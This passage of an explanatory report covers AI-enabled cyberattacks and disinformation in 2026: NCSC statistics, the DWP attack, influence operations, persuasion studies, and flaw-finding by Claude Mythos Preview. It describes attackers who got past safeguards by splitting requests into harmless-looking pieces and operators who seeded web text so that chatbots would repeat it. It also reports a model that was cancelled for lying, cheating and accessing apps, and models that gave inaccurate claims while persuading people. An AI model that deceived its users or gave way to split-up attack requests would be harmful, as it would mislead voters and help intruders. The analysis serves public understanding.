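On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) then reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that an NCSC post of 24 November described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, affecting organizations in several sectors. Some of the attacks interrupted services, and others gave intruders access they could use later.

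The NCSC gave three reasons: the frameworks are easy to get, capable open models are cheap to run, and illegal resellers offer access to commercial ones. It named Artex as the framework getting the most attention. Hackers reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC listed five other frameworks and expected the names to keep changing.

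The NCSC did not say how many attacks it had seen or what it compared that number with, so "marked" is a judgment that outsiders cannot check. The one independent figure comes from the security company Infrawatch, which counted 8,105 machines on the internet running such frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. That shows how widely people have adopted the tools, but some of those users must be legitimate security testers.

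The frameworks also try so many things so quickly that a victim who keeps good records can easily spot them. This helps defenders, but it makes AI attacks harder to count, because the ones that are easiest to recognize are the clumsy ones. A patient spy who asks a model for advice and types the commands by hand would leave no such trace. The reported rise is therefore good evidence about attacks that use these frameworks, but weak evidence about other kinds. The NCSC warned that later frameworks might be built for stealth.

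### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Two days after that post, on Thursday 26 November, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. It spends more than any other British government department. The DWP took its online welfare and pensions services down as a precaution and announced the disruption on 27 November. It first called the disruption an incident and later an attack. The services were still offline on 1 December, and the government had not said when they would return.

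Payments continued. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), people could not manage their claims online, but the department promised not to penalize anyone who missed an appointment or could not report a change in circumstances because of the attack. As far as anyone has said publicly, the long outage was the department's own choice. The government has not disclosed how the hackers got in or whether they damaged anything.

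On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack that used AI tools, and later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that other official statements that day were more careful: Downing Street said the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI, and Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told Parliament that his department believed AI tools had enabled it. Nobody identified the tools or the agency that made the assessment.

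Speed alone is poor evidence of AI. Ordinary scripts have tried thousands of passwords a minute for decades, and in Poland a simple script could have done the automated part of the sabotage. Stronger evidence would be an intruder that read each error message and changed its approach within a second or two. A script cannot do that without instructions for that particular error, and a person cannot do it that fast. The "nature" of the activity may refer to something like this, or to traffic that investigators recognized from a known framework, since the NCSC had just said that the frameworks are easy to detect. But Burnham did not elaborate, and a victim usually sees much less than a company such as Anthropic, which had the hackers' instructions to its model.

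"AI-enabled" also covers very different attacks, from those where people run the operation and have a model write some code to those where an agent carries out most of it. Burnham did not say which kind this was. He used the attack to support his call for humans to keep control of AI systems, which would be much more relevant to the second kind than to the first.

The government has not named a suspect. The attacker could be a state, a criminal gang or a teenager, and the cheap tools available in 2026 make a teenager more plausible than before. The department said it had "no evidence of customer data loss", although some of the affected systems hold personal data. The investigation is unfinished, so that assessment could change.

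Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review at the DWP, and a rapid check of every department's defenses. The results may show that AI mattered less than the state of the department's systems. Both could have played a part, though an AI attack would be a less embarrassing explanation than neglected systems. In January 2026 the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years and that it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses by 2030.

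### What the NCSC's incident figures can show

The NCSC received more reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 than in the year before, but fewer cases needed its support and fewer were nationally significant. It received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. For the year before, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives 1,727 reports, 429 cases that needed support and 204 nationally significant ones. There were 89 nationally significant cases the year before that.

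| Year to August | Reports | Needed support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The reported fall of about 60 percent in serious incidents is hard to reconcile with what the NCSC said during the year, when officials were warning of a growing threat. Its head, Richard Horne, has used a figure of four such incidents a week, which dates from October 2025 and is 204 incidents divided by 52 weeks. He repeated it in April 2026 and said the rate had held fairly steady, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the new reporting year would have passed 80 incidents before the end of January, but the final count works out at about one and a half a week.

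One possible explanation is that the NCSC tightened its definition of "nationally significant", which covered the top three of its six grades of severity in 2025. Eighteen incidents in that group were "highly significant", meaning they seriously affected central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population (Professional Security, 2025). A stricter reading of the third grade could remove many cases without any change in the attacks. The agency also took on a smaller share of the reports it received, 18 percent instead of 25, which fits a stricter approach and a milder year equally well. Alternatively, Horne's April figure may have repeated the previous year's average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) treated it as a reference to the old total of 204.

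The NCSC has not publicly explained the difference between 204 and 80. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, gives the figure of 80 without comparing it with 204 or mentioning a new definition. Without an explanation from the agency, these numbers are not proof that serious attacks have fallen, and the "four a week" figure that the press still repeated in May is no more reliable.

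In June 2026, Horne reported more than 200 incidents that affected critical national infrastructure or the organizations that support it, three-quarters of them with suspected links to states. This count covers June 2025 to May 2026 and a different set of victims, so it cannot be subtracted from either annual total.

These figures can't show much about AI, because the NCSC does not publish how many incidents involved it and the latest reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the rise that the agency described in November. The count for the year to August 2027 will be the first to include that rise.

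### Why old weaknesses are enough

In nearly all its warnings, the NCSC has said that AI speeds up known methods of attack but does not create new ones. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use that the agency saw in real attacks in the year to August made a new class of attack possible. The November post similarly said that the frameworks do not let a typical attacker do anything new.

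The NCSC's annual review found that many successful intrusions exploited known flaws for which a patch existed. The frameworks used in the autumn attacks often do not need such flaws. They look for default passwords, leaked login details and badly configured services. None of these is a flaw in the software itself, so a company could install every patch on the day it comes out and still be vulnerable.

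AI can do a lot of harm just by making attacks cheaper, even if it gives attackers no new techniques and fails more often than skilled people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang spends £5,000 on skilled labor for each attempted break-in and succeeds once in 20 attempts. Each success costs it £100,000, so it profits only from victims who will pay more than that. The gang then switches to an AI tool that costs £500 per attempt and succeeds once in 40. Each success now costs £20,000, so the gang can break into five victims for the former cost of one, and many small firms become profitable to attack.

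If basic security, such as better passwords and settings, cut the tool's success rate from one in 40 to one in 400, each success would cost £200,000, twice what it cost when people did the work. Real gangs are also limited by the need to negotiate ransoms and launder the money. Using the tool also gives defenders more failed attempts to detect, 195 in the example instead of 19.

Spy agencies are usually limited by a shortage of skilled people. If Anthropic's estimate is right and AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the Chinese campaign, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The true figure would be lower because people still have to check the work of a model that invents passwords, choose the targets, and use the information collected.

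A good objection to the NCSC's framing is that some defenses worked only because attackers had limited time. The agency's own example is a forgotten key, an exposed credential that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI tool can find in minutes. The weakness is not new, but its owner was fairly safe before and is not now. The distinction between new attacks and faster old ones matters for deciding what to fix, but less for predicting how many organizations will be harmed.

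The NCSC also has an institutional reason to stress continuity, since its advice for the past decade has been to get the basics right. But the advice seems to fit the evidence, because the autumn's attackers mostly targeted lapses in basic security. The agency says good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### The NCSC's projections to 2028

British intelligence assessments express probability on a fixed scale, in which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75, "highly likely" 80 to 90 and "almost certain" 95 or more.

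On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside its annual review. The agency considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by then. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) It also considers it highly likely that Russia and China will use AI routinely in their cyber operations. Horne added that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and is the best placed to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. In June the agency had said that attackers would highly likely use AI against known flaws in the old technology that much of this infrastructure runs on. However, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026),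 the NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change hostile actors' aims.

The ransomware forecast, which several newspapers led with, is less dramatic than it sounds because fairly little has to happen for it to come true. Criminals already attack hospitals and their suppliers with ransomware, and programmers of every kind now use AI to write code, so it would be surprising if no such attack by 2028 involved malware that a model had helped to write. The forecast does not cover how much damage the attack would do or whether AI would make it worse. A forecast of how many hospitals will have to cancel operations would be far more useful, though also much harder to make.

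The agency's forecasts have been reasonably accurate where anyone can check them. In January 2024 it said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, though unevenly. The number of nationally significant incidents had more than doubled by August 2025, but nobody has shown that AI was the reason. In May 2025 the agency said advanced attacks that were fully automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. The campaign that Anthropic discovered four months later came closer to full automation than most people expected, though its operators still approved the important steps.

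The main risk to the NCSC's assessment is that the tools will improve faster than the agency updates it. In early December, a week after saying in a November post that attackers' frameworks offered nothing new, the agency published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts are compatible because the first was about the cheap tools that criminals use and Haigh's was about frontier models, but they will remain so only while the cheap tools stay well behind those models.

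## How states use AI for disinformation

Keast-Butler's remark about weaponized algorithms also fits influence operations, a kind of attack that involves no hacking. In these operations, a state or group covertly tries to change what people in another country believe or do, usually far below the threshold of war. Language models can write the messages, and the algorithms that recommend posts on social networks help determine who sees them. In the text ThePrint published, the director does not connect AI with Russia's attacks on "democratic processes" and "public trust". The evidence that states use AI this way comes largely from AI companies, which sometimes catch the operators among their own customers.

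### How an influence operation works

States can use AI models to draft, translate and illustrate disinformation for almost nothing. Previously, a government that wanted to persuade voters in several countries had to hire people who could write convincingly in each language. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using an OpenAI model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the older ones.

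The operators also need accounts to post the material. Each account needs a name, a face and a plausible life, and the platform must not notice that one team runs them all. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one such team in China, which probably worked at a private company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and investors, and asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to their accounts automatically. In their work reports, they recommended giving each account an everyday personality and keeping backup accounts.

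A post then has to reach people who don't already follow the account. Recommendation systems tend to favor posts that get early reactions, so false accounts like and repost one another to imitate public interest. The Chinese team studied how Facebook's recommendations, groups and hashtags could extend its reach, and considered buying advertisements. A model can write a hundred supporting comments that each sound like a different person, but it can't give an account real followers. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that AI-generated content was not the decisive factor in how much engagement posts received. The popularity of the accounts that posted it probably mattered more.

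Some operators may also be writing text for chatbots to read. AI companies train models on text from the web, and many chatbots search the web before they answer, so publishing enough copies of a false story may get a chatbot to repeat it to people who would never visit a propaganda site. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

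Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in 2025 on false stories from the network, and about a third of their answers repeated the stories. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Only 5 percent of 416 answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard built its test around claims it knew the network had spread, which would push its figure up. Seeding probably works best on obscure questions, where a chatbot has few other sources to draw on.

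Operators also use AI for office work, which can expose them. Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In the same piece, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught.

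### What recent operations achieved

OpenAI rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. An operation in Category One stays on one platform and within one community. It reaches Category Four when mainstream media pick up its material, Five when politicians or celebrities do, and Six when it provokes a policy response or a call for violence.

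| Operation | Output | Known audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on American technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no reaction to most posts | 1 |
| Russian channels with an AI newsreader | 106 videos | About 1,900 followers per channel; 255,000 YouTube views | 3, later in doubt |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Generally 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low 3 |
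| Iranian "Bogus Bylines" | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen small to medium outlets | 4 |
| Russian "Dark Clark" | More than 60 articles, forged documents, staged events | News reports and comments by politicians | 5 |

One of the Chinese campaigns blamed AI data centers for Americans' electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs with cartoons, and its operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, since it depends on data centers and a connected network had spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. But it gave both campaigns the lowest rating, which a company trying to inflate the threat is unlikely to have done.

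The Burke Institute called itself an Israeli "expert community" on its website, which ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the site came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site, not for these articles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that the institute listed at least three of the American think tank's current and former experts as affiliates, and that none had heard of the institute. Some real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia.

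Dark Clark spread furthest. Its operators posed as education officials in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held such an event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

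The same operators ran a research center whose employees in Latin America did not know they worked for Russians. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* describes them as paid researchers whose work was largely legitimate. AI made this operation easier to run, but AI-generated fake material was a minority of the work.

The Iranian operators relied more on AI. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write emails pitching them to editors. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran. The operation also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. Established outlets gave the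 articles readers and a reputation that a language model cannot generate, and OpenAI concluded that planting stories in them had reached more people than posting from false accounts.

### How far conversations with AI change opinions

Controlled experiments have found language models to be quite persuasive. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

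A conversation with an AI model moved opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a short message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. The most persuasive setup the researchers could build shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed.

The techniques that increased persuasion most were extra training aimed at persuading people and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. This fits poorly with the warning by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, on 5 December 2026 that "AI scales personalized manipulation." Large-scale manipulation may well be possible, but the experiment gives little reason to think that personalization is the main danger.

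Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the most persuasive setup, nearly 30 percent of the model's checkable claims were inaccurate. The false claims may not be what made it persuasive, since a model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of true points and start inventing them. Still, someone who trains a model only to persuade will probably get one that also misleads people, even without asking for lies.

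In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI model could change voters' preferences in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

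### Why persuasive models can still have little effect

The experiments measured the effect of conversations on people who had agreed to them, but a covert operator first has to find people and hold their attention. Suppose an operation posts 10,000 comments that get 50 views each, or 500,000 views in all. If one view in a thousand leads to a real conversation, the operation talks to 500 people. If each of them moves by 10 points and keeps 40 percent of the change after a month, the result is a 4-point shift among 500 people, which no opinion poll would detect. The owner of a chatbot with 50 million regular users could produce the same shift in all of them, at least if nobody noticed the slant and switched to another chatbot.

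*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Zhongren Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as actual campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods. However, they considered traditional methods much easier to expand, because campaigns can buy an audience for an advertisement but have no comparable way to get millions of people to talk to a political chatbot.

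Most of the published operations also used AI for posts and articles, which did worse than conversation in the British experiment. A state that wanted to use conversation could create fake accounts that befriend people and talk to them for weeks, or pressure a company whose chatbot people already use. None of the operations in the table relied mainly on either approach.

Better operations may exist that nobody has caught. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese campaign against critics at home and abroad that ran thousands of false accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help plan an attack on the Japanese prime minister's reputation, but the campaign did not depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI says the Chinese strategy favors open-weight models on local computers, which are as hard to monitor in disinformation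 as they are in hacking. Still, a campaign that reached millions would leave public traces even if the people behind it stayed hidden, so investigators are more likely to miss who is responsible than to miss a huge audience.

### The trouble with measuring disinformation

Even an accurate audience figure shows only how many people saw something. The Russian newsreader's videos had between 87 and 63,300 views each, but OpenAI (2025) found no sign that anyone had shared the YouTube videos further or that the media had cited them. OpenAI had originally put the operation in Category Three, largely because the operation appeared to have British websites as partners. Later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional.

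The operators' own figures are even less reliable. Internal reports from the October 2026 cases appeared to exaggerate results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. An intelligence service that intercepted such reports could easily overestimate the threat.

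The best way to measure a disinformation campaign's effect would be to compare similar people who did and did not see its posts, but researchers can rarely do that when the campaign is covert. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) came close when they studied Russian posts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. They combined surveys of about 1,500 users with data on the accounts those users followed. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study can't rule out small effects or effects on other platforms, and the campaign predated large language models. It shows, however, that a high exposure count can come mostly from a small group of people who already agree with the message.

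### The false call between Burnham and Macron

In early December 2026, an anonymous user posted a supposed transcript of a phone call between Andy Burnham and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, on the blogging site Medium. In it, they agree to keep the war in Ukraine going until at least 2029 and to take Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, from Russia. The account had fewer than 20 followers and no other posts. The text was in Japanese and English. The English version dated the call to 2008, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Burnham's office denies he spoke with Macron on Oct 16 about war* (2026). Britain and France both said the call never happened.

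Alexander Kots, a pro-Kremlin war correspondent, shared the transcript on Telegram on 2 December, and his post drew more than 200,000 views, according to RTVE's *La falsa llamada entre Macron y Burnham viralizada por el Kremlin* (2026). Russian state media covered it that evening. The Kremlin's spokesman insisted the transcript was genuine, and the foreign ministry summoned the British and French ambassadors.

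Metreweli mentioned the story in her speech on 5 December, saying that Russian media had spread a "completely fake story" about the two leaders that week, according to The Kyiv Independent's *MI6 chief blasts fake Macron-Burnham call, warns of Russian disinformation*. She accused the Russian media only of spreading it, and IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) points out that she did not establish whether AI had produced it. A listener could easily have taken the call as an example of AI manipulation, however, because she had mentioned AI in the sentence before.

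The evidence about who wrote the transcript is much weaker than the evidence about who spread it. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, cited two sources close to the Kremlin who blamed the Social Design Agency, a political consultancy under American, European and British sanctions. Heute's *Putins neue Propaganda-Lüge über Krieg mit Europa* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. The Japanese text spells MI6 with a hyphen, as Russian does, which suggests that a Russian speaker worked on it, though not necessarily for the state.

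There is no public evidence that AI was involved. Investigators have only a short text to examine, and no recording. The grammatical mistakes in both languages are weak evidence against a current language model, which would normally write cleaner English and Japanese. However, a forger could have added the mistakes or used a poor translation program. Forging the text would not have required AI. In 1924 British newspapers published the Zinoviev letter, a forged message from Moscow to British communists, four days before a general election.

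A fake video from 2024 left much better evidence. It appeared to show the French channel France 24 reporting a Ukrainian plot to kill Macron, and it took a similar route through Telegram and Russian state media to former president Dmitry Medvedev. In *Did France 24 air a segment claiming Ukraine ordered Emmanuel Macron's assassination?*, Khatsenkova (2024) identified it as a deepfake in which AI had imitated a real presenter's voice. His lips did not match the sound. However, a recording doesn't always show whether AI was used. When a false clip of Macron criticizing Trump circulated in 2025, Full Fact's *Fake video of Emmanuel Macron claiming Donald Trump blocked his car* (2025) could not determine whether the voice came from AI, ordinary editing or an impersonator.

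The effect of the Burnham story is also hard to judge. A video by Maxim Katz, a Russian opposition politician who called the transcript idiotic, passed 787,000 views, according to N1's *Ruska lažna vijest o Macronu i Burnhamu*, so much of the story's audience encountered it as a joke. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, still used it to rule out negotiations with Burnham, Macron and their teams. One of Meduza's sources said the aim was to keep Europeans out of the talks on Ukraine. If so, the forgers did not need to convince anyone in Britain or France. But the Kremlin had shown little interest in European involvement before the transcript appeared, so the transcript may only have given Lavrov a new excuse to exclude Europeans.

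## Why fast releases of AI models have effects that are hard to predict

Keast-Butler said that models had been coming out at an "ever faster pace" since the AI Safety Summit of 2023, and release dates support this. In 2023, OpenAI released one flagship model, GPT-4, and updated it in November. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 a year later. GPT-6 Astra followed in early September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called this pace "breakneck speed". Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and June 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, according to t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and in October 2026 it announced K3.1 Pro, which is about three times as large.

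Giving two models the same task is a better way to measure pace than counting releases, because a company can put a new number on a small improvement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether two Anthropic models could turn known flaws in the web browser Firefox into working attacks. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, produced 181 working attacks. In March, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but a month later that description was a poor guide to its newest model.

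### The path from training to public use

Unexpected effects can begin in training. Anthropic did not set out to teach Mythos Preview to hack, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, hacking material ended up in Moonshot's training data, apparently by accident.

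The developer's staff then test the model, usually on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks. Benchmark results are misleading if the model saw the answers in training. A benchmark also stops being useful once a model solves nearly everything in it, as Mythos Preview did with most of Anthropic's security benchmarks. Anthropic switched to having the model search real software for unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized.

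Outside testers may also examine the model before its release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that AISI found Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. These simulations show whether a model can carry out an attack, but not how many people will try one or how many of them will get caught.

Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block them. Hacking requests are hard to screen because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Strict filters hinder defenders, but loose ones let attackers through, especially those who split the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese group did with Claude in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong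 enough for a model like Mythos Preview.

A developer can then release the model to a few vetted users first. Such a staged release allows more time, but vetted users are unusually careful, so the developer learns little from them about what careless or hostile users will do when they get access. After general release, the developer relies on monitoring, which means searching usage records for signs of abuse and banning the accounts responsible. Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage campaign this way, but only after the hackers had broken into some of their targets.

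### Why tests miss so much

Tests cover a tiny sample of what people will do with a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the harmful behavior. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, it will happen about 100 times a day. Real testers do better because they look for trouble instead of sampling at random, but they can only look for the kinds of trouble they have thought of.

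Users also add tools that the testers did not have. For its search, Anthropic put the model in a sealed-off computer with a program's source code and asked it, in a paragraph of ordinary English, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then worked on the most promising files, and a last copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. This setup left the model itself unchanged but made it work more like a research team than a program that answers questions. Nobody can test more than a small fraction of the sequences in which a model might use its tools. Moonshot said in 2025 that its own model could use tools 200 to 300 times in a row without human help, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*.

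The effect of a new skill also depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt it faster, because a model that is better at patching software flaws is also better at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues compare the situation with the early days of fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program random input until it crashes. People feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it is now a standard tool of defense. The researchers expect language models to become one too eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

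The developer of an open-weight model also cannot correct a mistake after release, because people who have downloaded the model can keep the old version, remove its safeguards and train it on whatever they like. The effects of the release therefore include anything people do with their copies years later, using tools that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

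When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it said the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could give a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the same number would then pass as both below a low limit and above a higher one. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in a list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash.

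Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen more findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had fuzzed for years. Anthropic thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, so old flaws that everyone has missed are not always dangerous.

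Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it could exploit flaws as well as find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about its ability to turn separate flaws into the pieces of an attack and then join them. Developing an exploit also took less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working one the next morning.

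Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated serious. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

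Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared them with Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project and found several problems. (His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities.) Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as serious, but the maintainers agreed on that label for only 51.3 percent. Of five findings sent to the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, one was a real vulnerability. Anthropic's counts of patched flaws were also inconsistent with one another.

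Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, and few projects had been checked as well beforehand as curl. Even if the maintainers are right every time, a little over half of the flaws Claude called serious would still be serious, and that is a very large number of flaws. Garrity considers AI an extremely useful tool for finding flaws, and his criticism applies better to the company's figures than to its main claim.

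### The backlog of unpatched flaws

Finding flaws quickly helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of flaws with patches had doubled to about 12 percent, but the number without patches had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and the projects fixed about 23 a week.

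The real backlog is smaller than that, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many of the reports also went out before an independent expert had checked them, so some must be false alarms. But the count leaves out most of what the models have found. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws by November, because people have to do the reviews.

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In the three weeks after the release of a tool for this purpose, Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI also concluded that defenders now had more flaws than they could handle. In its Patch the Planet program, security engineers check each finding before it reaches the maintainers and help write the patch.

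### A worked example of the patching race

Some invented numbers show why speed matters. Suppose a defender finds a flaw and the maintainers need ten weeks to fix it. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of finding the same flaw in any given week, the chance that they find it before the patch is ready is about 10 percent. If AI raises their weekly chance to 10 percent, that risk rises to 65 percent. Writing the patch in two weeks instead of ten would lower it to 19 percent.

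Publishing the patch also helps attackers write an exploit, so server owners are in another race to install it first. Suppose 100,000 servers run the software, and every ten days half of the remaining unpatched servers get the patch. The table shows how many servers are still exposed when attackers have a working exploit, and how that number changes if owners install the patch faster.

| Time for half the remaining servers to get the patch | Exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if the exploit takes 2 days |
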